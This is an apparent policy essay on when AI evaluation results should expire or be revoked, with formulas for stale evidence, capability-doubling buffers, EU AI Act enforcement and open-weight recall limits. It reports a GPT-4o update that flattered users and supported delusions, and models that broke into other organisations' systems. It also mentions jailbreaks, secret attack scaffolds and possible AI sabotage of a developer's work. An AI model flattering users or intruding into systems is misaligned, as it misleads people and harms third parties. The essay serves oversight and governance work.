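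Version names are a poor guide to whether a model has changed, since Mythos Preview improved without a change of name. Averages can also mislead. In Gringras's tests, the scaffolds made little difference overall but greatly affected particular models. A company may therefore be unable to tell whether a change is material without running the test again.

The aviation rule at least uses a better criterion, which is whether the change could alter a particular conclusion. The browser clearly matters to the finding about leaked code and probably doesn't matter to the server's block on approving changes. Evaluators could agree on a threshold for each finding in advance and run a short test after every update.

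Short tests can miss small changes. If an update raised the rate of successful code theft from zero to 2%, a test with 60 attempts would still record no thefts about 30% of the time. Whether that miss rate is acceptable depends on how much harm one theft could do, so a single definition of material change for all AI systems is unlikely to work.

### Threats from outside and too many alarms

R-BED's change table lists only components inside the system that the company operates. None of them would change if an outsider built a better scaffold, as the Naptime project did for GPT-4 Turbo. A company can add outside events, such as the publication of a new jailbreak, to a record's invalidation triggers. The EU's code of practice has a similar trigger. This works for attacks that become public, but not for a scaffold that an attacker keeps secret.

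Srivastava's rule for risks that nobody is monitoring is sensible: the absence of a warning never counts as evidence of safety, so the claim stays unresolved. But the rule doesn't tell the company when to look again.

More sensitive triggers would catch more changes, but people may stop taking them seriously. Brundage and colleagues caution auditors against overreacting to changes. If every edit to a prompt requires a review, staff may start approving edits without reading them. Hsu and colleagues describe the same danger when people approve an agent's actions. If they approve every request, the agent is more independent than its profile indicates. Owners can also reduce their workload by listing fewer dependencies or calling a major change minor.

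Under R-BED, staff who can't keep up with the alerts must refer the problem to a higher authority, because an alert that nobody reviews does not count as monitoring. This makes the overload visible, but someone still has to provide more reviewers or decide which alerts can wait.

### Does a backstop date help?

A backstop date is an expiry date that applies even if all the conditions still seem to hold. The certificates and agent profiles both have one, and R-BED's register makes one optional for each piece of evidence. Srivastava suggests that permission to operate should last at most 90 days for the systems that need the closest monitoring and a year for those that need the least. The coding agent's profile lasts a month. All of these periods are illustrations and are not based on data.

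A backstop date works best against unreported changes and accumulated patches, because a full retest covers the system as it is that day, including any changes people missed. It also limits the harm from misjudging which changes are material, since a change wrongly called minor remains untested only until the next renewal. The company can therefore use less sensitive triggers for low-risk changes, which should reduce false alarms. The date helps against secret attacks only if evaluators retest with newer scaffolds and larger budgets.

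Much depends on what the owner has to do to renew. Hsu and colleagues mention the possibility of revoking every profile automatically after a fixed number of days unless someone reasserts or revalidates it with fresh information. Revalidating means running tests, but reasserting could mean much less, since the lowest level of profile relies on the institution's own documents and settings, without tests. An owner could then renew the profile in good faith without knowing that a filter had stopped working.

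## How could an expiry date be calculated?

R-BED's 90-day expiry date is illustrative. To set one on a firmer basis, a company could estimate how often similar results stop being true, and weigh the harm of relying on an outdated result against the cost of a new evaluation. For a capability result, it could also work out how soon rising capabilities will use up the safety buffer below a danger threshold. The inputs to both calculations below are invented unless a source is named.

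### Time spent relying on a stale result

Suppose that events that invalidate a result, such as a new jailbreak or an unannounced update, happen at random, on average λ (lambda) times a year. Evaluators test the system, the result expires after T years, and nobody notices an event until the next evaluation.

The chance that no event has happened by time t is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The chance that the result is stale at that moment is therefore 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole validity period gives S, the expected share of the time that the result is stale:

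S = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, S is roughly λT/2, because the chance of an event during the period is about λT and an event comes on average halfway through, leaving the result stale for the other half.

| Invalidating events | Valid for 3 months | Valid for 6 months | Valid for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every four years (λ = 0.25) | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| One a year (λ = 1) | 12% | 21% | 37% |
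| One every three months (λ = 4) | 37% | 57% | 75% |
| One a month (λ = 12) | 68% | 83% | 92% |

At λ = 1, the shortcut λT/2 works well for three months, giving 12.5%. For a year it gives 50%, which is too high because it also counts events that occur after a result is already stale.

These figures are averages over the validity period, and the risk is higher near the end. At λ = 1, the chance that a 12-month result is stale averages 37% but reaches 63% on the last day. An insurer who relies on the result just before it expires therefore takes a much bigger risk than the average.

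### Adding revocation

Suppose someone discovers 80% of the events and revokes the result two weeks after each one, and no new result replaces it until the 12 months end. At λ = 1, the share of the year in which people rely on a stale result falls from 37% to about 9%. Most of that 9% comes from events nobody discovers, and about two percentage points come from the two-week delays.

On these numbers, a one-year result with good revocation is stale for less of the time than a three-month result without it, and needs a quarter as many evaluations. But the company would have no valid result for about 28% of the year on average, which could be expensive if customers or regulators insisted on one.

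The 80% may also be the wrong figure to use. An attacker who finds a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, just as the thief in the café has good reason to block the browser's query. If revocation fails in the cases that matter, the stale share there goes back to 37%.

### Balancing harm against the cost of testing

Testing more often reduces stale time but costs more. Li and Feigenbaum described this balance in words for web certificates, and argued that people with different risks should set different limits on how old a confirmation may be. It can also be written as a sum. Let c be the cost of one evaluation, h the harm expected from a full year of relying on a stale result, and p the share of events that revocation catches, assuming for simplicity that it catches them at once. The expected cost per year is then roughly:

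c/T + h(1 − p)λT/2

The first part is the yearly bill for evaluations, which falls as T gets longer. The second part is the expected harm, which rises. The total is lowest where the two parts are equal, which happens when:

T = √(2c / (λh(1 − p)))

Suppose an evaluation costs $0.5 million, within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited audit. Suppose also that λ = 1 and that h is $20 million, which could stand for a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster. Without revocation, the best interval is 82 days. The company would spend about $2.2 million a year on evaluations and expect the same amount in harm. If revocation catches 75% of events, the best interval doubles to 163 days and the total cost halves.

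Using the exact formula for S instead of the shortcut gives 88 and 194 days. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

p should be the share of the *harm* that revocation prevents. If revocation catches 80% of events but the other 20% cause 95% of the harm, p is 0.05 and the interval is 84 days. A company that used 0.8 would choose 183 days and run more than twice the intended risk.

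### How engineers test shutdown valves

Engineers at chemical plants have used this kind of calculation for decades. A shutdown valve may stay open for years and then have to close in an emergency. It can get stuck without anyone noticing, so engineers test it at fixed intervals. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, they calculate the average probability that it will fail when needed. If a single valve has a constant failure rate and engineers ignore the time taken by tests and repairs, the formula is the same as the one for S, and they use the same shortcut, λT/2.

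One of the standard's safety levels requires this probability to be below 1%. A valve that gets stuck once a century on average meets the requirement with a yearly test, because its probability of failure is about 0.5%. An AI result with λ = 1 would need a new evaluation every week to stay below 1%, and about two a week to match the valve's 0.5%.

Engineers can also move a valve part of the way without shutting down the plant. This shows whether the valve is stuck but not whether it seals properly, and it lets them wait longer between full tests. Quick automated tests could play the same role between full AI evaluations. Suppose that at λ = 1 a weekly test catches 60% of invalidating events and the company fixes each problem immediately. The stale share of a six-month result then falls from 21% to about 10%. Nearly all of that 10% comes from events the weekly test cannot detect, so running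 it daily would hardly help.

The same applies to full evaluations. The formula assumes that each one detects anything that has gone wrong since the last, which isn't true if evaluators keep reusing an old scaffold.

Valve engineers have much better data, often from many similar valves in similar conditions. They also don't usually face an opponent looking for new ways to jam the valve, so past failure rates are a reasonable guide to the future.

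### Where would λ come from?

Nobody has a reliable λ for AI evaluation results. *The AI Evaluability Gap* predicts that it will vary widely: evidence about a simple classifier in a stable environment would decay slowly, while evidence about an AI agent in a changing market would decay fast. The effect of a result's age also depends on the task. Iacono points out that a new model may barely improve on a task that older models had nearly mastered, but GPT-5 scored 74.9% on a coding benchmark where GPT-4o had scored 33.2%, though the test set-ups differed.

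*Position* (2026) suggests basing validity on how rigorous the evidence is, so that ratings by a crowd of people might stay valid for weeks, a controlled study for months and a formal proof indefinitely. This is simple to apply, but rigour doesn't determine how long a result lasts. Even a careful study will go out of date next week if the developer updates the model then.

A better method would be to count how many results stop being true over a known period. If a company followed 40 results for six months each, it would have 20 result-years of data. If 15 of those results had stopped being true, λ would be at least 0.75 a year, and a little more if the company excluded the time after each result failed. The true figure would probably be higher still, because the company can only count the failures it finds out about.

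Finding no events is weak evidence of a low λ unless there is a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, if nothing has happened in N result-years, the 95% upper confidence limit for λ is 3/N. For the two-year-old frozen model with no reported incidents, that limit is 1.5 events a year, so its record is weaker evidence than it seems.

A rough estimate of λ may be good enough to set an interval, because of the square root in the formula. If the true rate is four times the estimate, the best interval is half as long as the one the company chose, and the company's total cost is 25% higher than it needed to be. That excess is tolerable when the harms are ordinary business losses.

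### When the harm could be catastrophic

If h is $20 billion instead of $20 million, the best interval falls from 82 days to less than three. A serious evaluation takes weeks, so it couldn't be repeated that often, and no expiry date could provide enough protection. The developer would need safeguards that work even if the result is wrong, or would have to restrict who can use the system.

The cost formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily and that money can offset it, which makes little sense for an irreversible disaster. A regulator could instead limit the chance that a result goes stale before it expires, which is 1 − e^(−λT). Keeping this chance below 5% would limit a result with λ = 1 to 19 days, or to about six months if invalidating events came once in ten years on average. A long validity period for a high-stakes result therefore needs good evidence that such events are rare.

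### Events that come together

The formulas assume that events are equally likely on any day. But outsiders may test a new model most heavily in its first weeks, when it is also most likely to have undiscovered problems. A short first validity period followed by longer ones would suit that pattern better than periods of equal length.

A single event can also invalidate several results. A safety case like Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro needs the model to lack only one of two abilities. Suppose there is a separate finding for each ability, and each expires after three months with λ = 1. If different events make the two findings stale, both are stale at the same time for only 1.7% of the period. If the same events affect both, for example because a better scaffold improves both abilities, both are stale for 12% of the period, and the second finding adds no protection.

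A valve and its backup can both fail for the same reason. Valve engineers call this common-cause failure and allow for it when they install a second valve. Evaluators would similarly need to allow for two findings being wrong for the same reason before counting them as independent support for a safety case.

### Calculating from the safety buffer

A capability result often says that a model is still some distance below a danger threshold. If capability grows at a steady rate, the time until it reaches the threshold is:

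T = D · log₂(threshold / (m × measured))

D is the time capability takes to double, and log₂ gives the number of doublings needed. The factor m allows for under-elicitation, so m = 2 means the model may be twice as capable as the test showed.

Capability here is usually measured as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. Suppose a model has a measured horizon of 4 hours and the threshold is 32 hours. If m = 2, the model's true horizon may be 8 hours, which is two doublings below the threshold. The buffer then lasts 8 months if D is 4 months, or 4 months if D is 2 months.

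The expiry date has to fall before the buffer runs out, because the next evaluation must be finished and any new safeguards in place by then. If this work takes two months, evaluators should start by month six in the first case and by month two in the second.

A developer can also reverse the calculation to choose an alert threshold like Google's, low enough that later models stay below the critical level until the next test. With six months between tests and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold would have to be about 5.7 hours. With a threshold of 16 hours, a later model could pass the 32-hour level before the next test.

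### How fast capabilities are doubling

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates a model's time horizon. METR times human experts on most of its software tasks, runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

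ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives doubling times based on METR's tasks. For cyber tasks, AISI has its own estimates, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports figures from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models alongside ten security professionals. METR published its latest update on November 20, 2026. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present new evaluations of public models, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the new doubling time.

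| Tasks | Period or date of estimate | Doubling time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Long-run average, as of August 2025 | about 6.9 months | ryan_greenblatt |
| Software | 2024 | about 6.1 months | ryan_greenblatt |
| Software | First eight months of 2025 | about 4.4 months | ryan_greenblatt |
| Software | Since late 2024, from METR's data | 4.2 months | AISI |
| Software | November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | Faisal |
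| Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | The Decoder |
| Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | The Decoder |
| Cyber | Estimate from November 2025 | 8 months | AISI |
| Cyber | Estimate from February 2026 | 4.7 months | AISI |

The expiry date depends heavily on which estimate is used. Two doublings take about 7 months at the fastest rate in the table and nearly 20 at the slowest. A developer who used AISI's November 2025 estimate would have expected a cyber buffer of two doublings to last 16 months. Three months later, AISI's new estimate would have cut that to about nine and a half months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

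Progress may still be speeding up. METR estimates that benchmark progress at Anthropic has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026), with a range of about 1.3-fold to 3-fold (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI probably caused much of this acceleration but has no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, 2026). If time horizons sped up by the same factor, an 8-month buffer would last about 4 months, with a range of under 3 to just over 6. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

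### A new model or the same one?

All these doubling times measure improvement from older models to newer ones, not improvement in any single model after its release. The buffer formula can therefore estimate when a developer's next models might reach a threshold, but it can't give an expiry date for a result about a frozen model.

A frozen model's measured horizon can still rise if someone gives it a better scaffold or more tokens, but these gains don't follow a steady doubling time. If a larger token budget made the model in the worked example six times as capable as the test showed, instead of twice (m = 6 instead of m = 2), the buffer would shrink from 8 months to less than 2. At m = 8, there would be no buffer.

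For a frozen model, it makes more sense to test with a large budget at the start, which brings m closer to 1, and then use the first calculation, with λ covering new scaffolds and attacks. For a model line, developers also need the buffer calculation.

### Errors in the measured horizon

Researchers seem to know the doubling time better than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size would shorten an 8-month buffer to about 3 months or lengthen it to nearly 13.

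The uncertainty is larger for the best models because they succeed on almost all the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With the 32-hour threshold, m = 2 and D = 4 months, the central estimate gives a buffer of less than two months, and the low end of the interval gives more than six. At the high end, the model is already past the threshold.

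METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so they could not have reliably tested a 32-hour threshold. The updated suite has longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for those tasks are estimates.

The threshold and the measurement also need to use the same kind of task. Faisal describes a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At 80% reliability, Naam found horizons of about 9 and 16 minutes on real work, while extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher. A developer who set the threshold for real work but measured the model on test tasks could expect danger about 20 months too early. If the threshold and the measurement used the same test tasks, most of this error would cancel out.

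### Sudden jumps

A doubling time describes smooth growth, but capabilities increase in steps when developers release models. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 12 hours. A four-month doubling time would have predicted less than eight hours. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours. By November, according to Faisal, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

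Horizons can also jump because some increases are easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a model can do 3-minute tasks, the next release could exceed a buffer of three doublings. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more evenly with the logarithm of task length, so this is less of a problem for the 4-hour example.

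Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. A doubling time is therefore useful for planning the next evaluation, but a forecast that the buffer will last for months is a poor reason to skip testing a new model. To allow for jumps, a developer could keep the buffer larger than the biggest increase between two recent releases and test every significantly stronger model, whatever the date.

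## What should happen when a result lapses?

An expiry date without a consequence is a soft-fail, because everyone keeps relying on the result after it lapses. Anthropic finished its evaluations three days late in 2024, and nothing changed for the people using its models. Under most current rules, even a three-month delay would have no automatic effect.

Hard-fail has its own dangers. If every lapse switched a system off, a hospital could lose a tool it depends on because the evaluators were fully booked.

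### From a label to a shutdown

There are several options between doing nothing and switching the system off. They differ in who pays, and in who would want to make an exception:

| Consequence | Who bears most of the cost | Who would be tempted to waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Public "lapsed" label | Customers, who have to decide what to do about it | Customers, by ignoring it |
| Grace period | Anyone harmed if the result is no longer true | Whoever grants it, by extending it |
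| Heavier monitoring | The developer, which pays for reviewers, and users, who lose some privacy | The developer, once alerts pile up |
| Narrower access | Customers who lose features, and the developer, which loses sales | The developer, for its largest customers |
| Treatment as if the model had reached the danger threshold | The developer, and legitimate users whom stricter filters block | The developer, if competitors don't do the same |
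| Withdrawal from service | Everyone who depends on the system | The developer, regulators and courts |

Labelling a result as lapsed is easy, but it puts the burden of responding on customers, most of whom can only stop using the product. That burden should fall on the developer, who can arrange a retest. Labels work best where an insurer or a purchasing rule forces customers to act on them.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36* reproduces the AI Act's grace period for certificates whose notified body closes. They can stay valid for nine months, but only if another notified body confirms in writing that it will take responsibility for the systems. The new body must complete a full assessment by the end of that time. AI evaluations could likewise give a developer extra time only if a named evaluator has accepted the job and the extension has a fixed end. Nine months would be too long for most capability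 results. If one invalidating event happens a year on average, the chance of at least one is 53% in nine months, compared with 4% in two weeks.

When a result lapses, a company can restrict only the access that the result supported. For example, if it no longer has a valid result showing that its coding agent can't leak code, it can disconnect the agent from the internet and leave everything else running.

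When a capability result lapses, a natural consequence is to treat the model as if it had reached the danger threshold. The result was the reason to believe the model was below the threshold, so without it the developer applies the protections the model would need above the threshold. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's policy describes protections such as robust filters, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. The developer pays much of the cost and can end it by testing, which is a good incentive to test on time. The incentive disappears if the model already has all these protections, as some of the strongest models do.

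The response should also depend on why the result lapsed. If its date has passed but there is no bad news, a label and a short grace period are enough at first, followed by the stricter protections. If someone has shown that the result is false, the developer should narrow access or withdraw the system immediately, without a grace period. Whoever writes the rules should settle these consequences in advance. DigiCert delayed its mass revocation after customers asked for exceptions, and an AI developer would face the same pressure if a hospital asked for one.

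### OpenAI withdraws an update

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how fast a developer can act. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how users soon reported that the model flattered them and even supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night, the company changed the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults, so the whole episode lasted about five days.

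None of the tests OpenAI ran before release measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the other signals were positive.

One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This may also explain why the user trial was reassuring. If people like being flattered, flattery will improve the results of a trial that measures what they like.

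An expiry date would not have helped here, because the favourable results were misleading from the first day and OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. Revocation worked because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version to restore. Users could also see the fault easily. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed that its biological weapons filters were off for contractors, a fault that lasted 11 months.

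OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behavioural problems even when the evidence is only qualitative. That lowers the standard of proof for stopping a release. The change seems right, because a delayed update does much less harm than a bad one. But OpenAI still decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough.

### Who should be able to revoke a result?

The developer can usually act fastest and knows most about the system, but it loses most by revoking a result. An outside evaluator can withdraw its own finding, but it can't take the model out of service, and it may fear losing access to the next model. A regulator can force a developer to act, but it needs evidence and has to follow a procedure. An insurer can refuse to cover systems that rely on the result. This may have much the same effect as revoking it, but only for the insurer's own customers, and the insurer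 gives up premiums.

It makes sense to let any of the first three suspend a result, and to require more evidence for permanent revocation than for suspension. The evidence needed also depends on the claim:

- **The model cannot do something.** One clear success under the stated conditions disproves this.
- **The safeguards block a kind of request.** One jailbreak that others can reproduce is enough to suspend the finding.
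- **The model rarely misbehaves.** A single bad answer proves little, so the evaluator needs to show that the rate is higher than the result stated.

The developer should receive the evidence and have a chance to reply. If the finding reveals a danger, the reply can come after the suspension. An appeal should not automatically put the result back in force, because a developer could then gain months just by appealing. Appeals need to be quick, though, because a mistaken suspension costs the developer sales that nobody will repay.

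The AI Act already gives developers some of this protection. A notified body that suspends, withdraws or restricts a certificate must act proportionately and give reasons, and the developer must be able to appeal (European Commission, *Article 44*). The notified body must also tell the national authority that oversees it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*). These powers will hardly matter until December 2027, because the EU has adopted the postponement the Commission proposed in 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

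### The AI Office's new powers

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can hold talks with the developer first and make any resulting safety commitments legally binding. Its powers over these models have applied since 2 August 2026.

A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A company might still risk the fine if it expected withdrawal to cost more.

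Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can, in urgent cases, keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission needs evidence of a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. Before it fines a developer, it must send its findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can review all these decisions (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*).

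The regulation also lets the Commission gather its own evidence. The Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's employees have, and can require the developer to turn off logging that would show what the Commission tested. It can reopen a closed case if the information behind its decision was misleading, or if the model's risks have changed significantly.

None of these powers takes effect just because an evaluation result is old. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice promise to proceed with a model only while its risks are acceptable, and otherwise to take steps such as restricting or withdrawing it (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)). But if a developer's report is late, the model stays on sale until someone at the AI Office decides to act. This is closer to revocation than to expiry, because it depends on the regulator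 finding out that the report is late.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, requests for information were the only enforcement reported.

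The first enforcement test of the EU's AI Act concerns incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission could recall a model that customers use, but might have no power over the tests in which the harm happened.

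The AI Office also depends on companies to report incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident. The office already knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. If the office learns of incidents only informally, it could easily miss one that should have led to a revocation.

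### "Other models can already do this"

Some company policies let a developer accept a risk partly because other companies' models already pose it. This reasoning relies on marginal risk, the extra risk one model adds to what is already there.

Google's framework applies this to misuse. When a model reaches a critical level, Google can consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are. The framework's rationale is that releasing one more model probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. Google can also accept its security against theft of a model's weights if it matches that of comparable models.

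GovAI recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

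This argument has some merit. If a careful developer withdraws a model and its users switch to a less protected one, misuse could increase. One company's withdrawal may also achieve little. Suppose five developers each offer a similar model, an attacker tries all of them, and each has an independent 10% chance of giving dangerous help. The attacker succeeds 41% of the time, and if one developer withdraws, this falls only to 34%. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds less than seven percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, even though the five models together add 41.

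When every developer reasons this way, each cites the others and none withdraws its model. The clause then works as a soft-fail, because the model stays in service for a reason unrelated to the evaluation, even when the evaluation has shown a danger or lapsed.

The argument is weaker for some risks than for others. A criminal who loses access to one model can switch to another, but the risk that a model might sabotage work inside the company that built it doesn't depend on which other models are available. Google's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists other public models as a consideration when judging deployment safeguards against misuse, but not when judging those for models that could automate AI research.

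The existence of similar models is mainly an argument against withdrawing a model when its result lapses. It is no reason to skip a retest, and a developer loses few customers by labelling the result as lapsed or monitoring the model more closely.

Anthropic has added some checks. If it relies heavily on marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. It also promises to disclose when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, or if every competitor with such a model had strong protections and its own were weaker. Both conditions require knowledge of other companies that Anthropic admits it will often lack. It says it may pause in other cases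 too.

A clause like this would be safer if it had its own expiry conditions. The developer would name the models used for comparison, and the justification would lapse if their developers withdrew them or strengthened their safeguards. The developer would also have to disclose that the original result had lapsed, so that nobody mistook "no worse than the others" for "safe". A regulator that applied the same rule to every developer would remove much of the need for the clause, and Anthropic states in its own policy that outside oversight of all the relevant developers would probably be best.

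### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI was able to withdraw its GPT-4o update because it ran the model on its own servers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and keep a copy. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. If evaluators later found that the model could help with a serious attack, Moonshot could take down its own copy and publish a warning. The Commission could ask for a recall, but the copies on other people's computers would still work.

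Most of the milder consequences fail because Moonshot can't monitor people who run the model themselves or limit what they do with it. Those users can also remove the model's filters or train it to stop refusing, so a finding about its safeguards may not apply at all to the version an attacker is using.

People who want to behave responsibly can still use an expiry date. Large models need expensive hardware, so many customers use them through hosting companies. When a result lapses, a host can add filters, restrict the model to customers it has checked, or stop offering the model. A bank choosing a model for its products can ask for a current result, and an insurer can charge more or refuse cover without one. These steps reduce accidents and make casual misuse harder, but they won't stop an attacker with a private copy of the model and enough computing power.

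Open-weight models are easier to retest because outsiders don't need the developer's permission, but nobody can act fully on a bad result. The developer of a closed model can act on one, but may limit who can run the tests.

A developer can revise its judgement of the risks and benefits after publishing a model's weights, but it can't undo the release, so the decision to publish has to account for everything that people might later do with them. If invalidating events happen once a year on average, a finding that a model isn't dangerous has only a 5% chance of remaining true for three years. Google's framework lets it accept the security risk of publishing weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

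An open model can also weaken the rules for closed ones. Because nobody can withdraw it, other developers can cite it indefinitely to argue that their own models add little risk. That argument may be fair for abilities the open model has, but it does not justify releasing a model that can do more.

### Does announcing a revocation help attackers?

A notice that a model's cyber safeguards no longer work is much more useful to attackers than a notice that a web certificate has been revoked. Attackers learn very little from the public list of revoked certificates, because it contains serial numbers and often no reasons. From a safeguard notice, attackers who didn't already know about the jailbreak would learn that one exists and which model to try.

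The evaluator should announce the suspension immediately but hold back the method, because keeping the revocation secret would leave customers and insurers relying on a result the evaluator knows is false. It would share the details privately with the developer, the regulator and any hosts, then publish them after a fix. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU code similarly requires that independent testers normally be allowed to publish within 30 business days, although a serious risk can justify a longer delay.

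If evaluators suspend results only when they find a serious flaw, even a notice without details reveals that they have found one. Suspending results for routine reasons as well, such as an untested update, would make each notice weaker evidence of a flaw. Expiry avoids this problem because the date is set months earlier, so it doesn't indicate whether anyone has found a flaw.

Developers cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a published attack may work on those copies for years. This makes the case for withholding the attack method much stronger, but hosts and buyers still need to know that the result is no longer valid.
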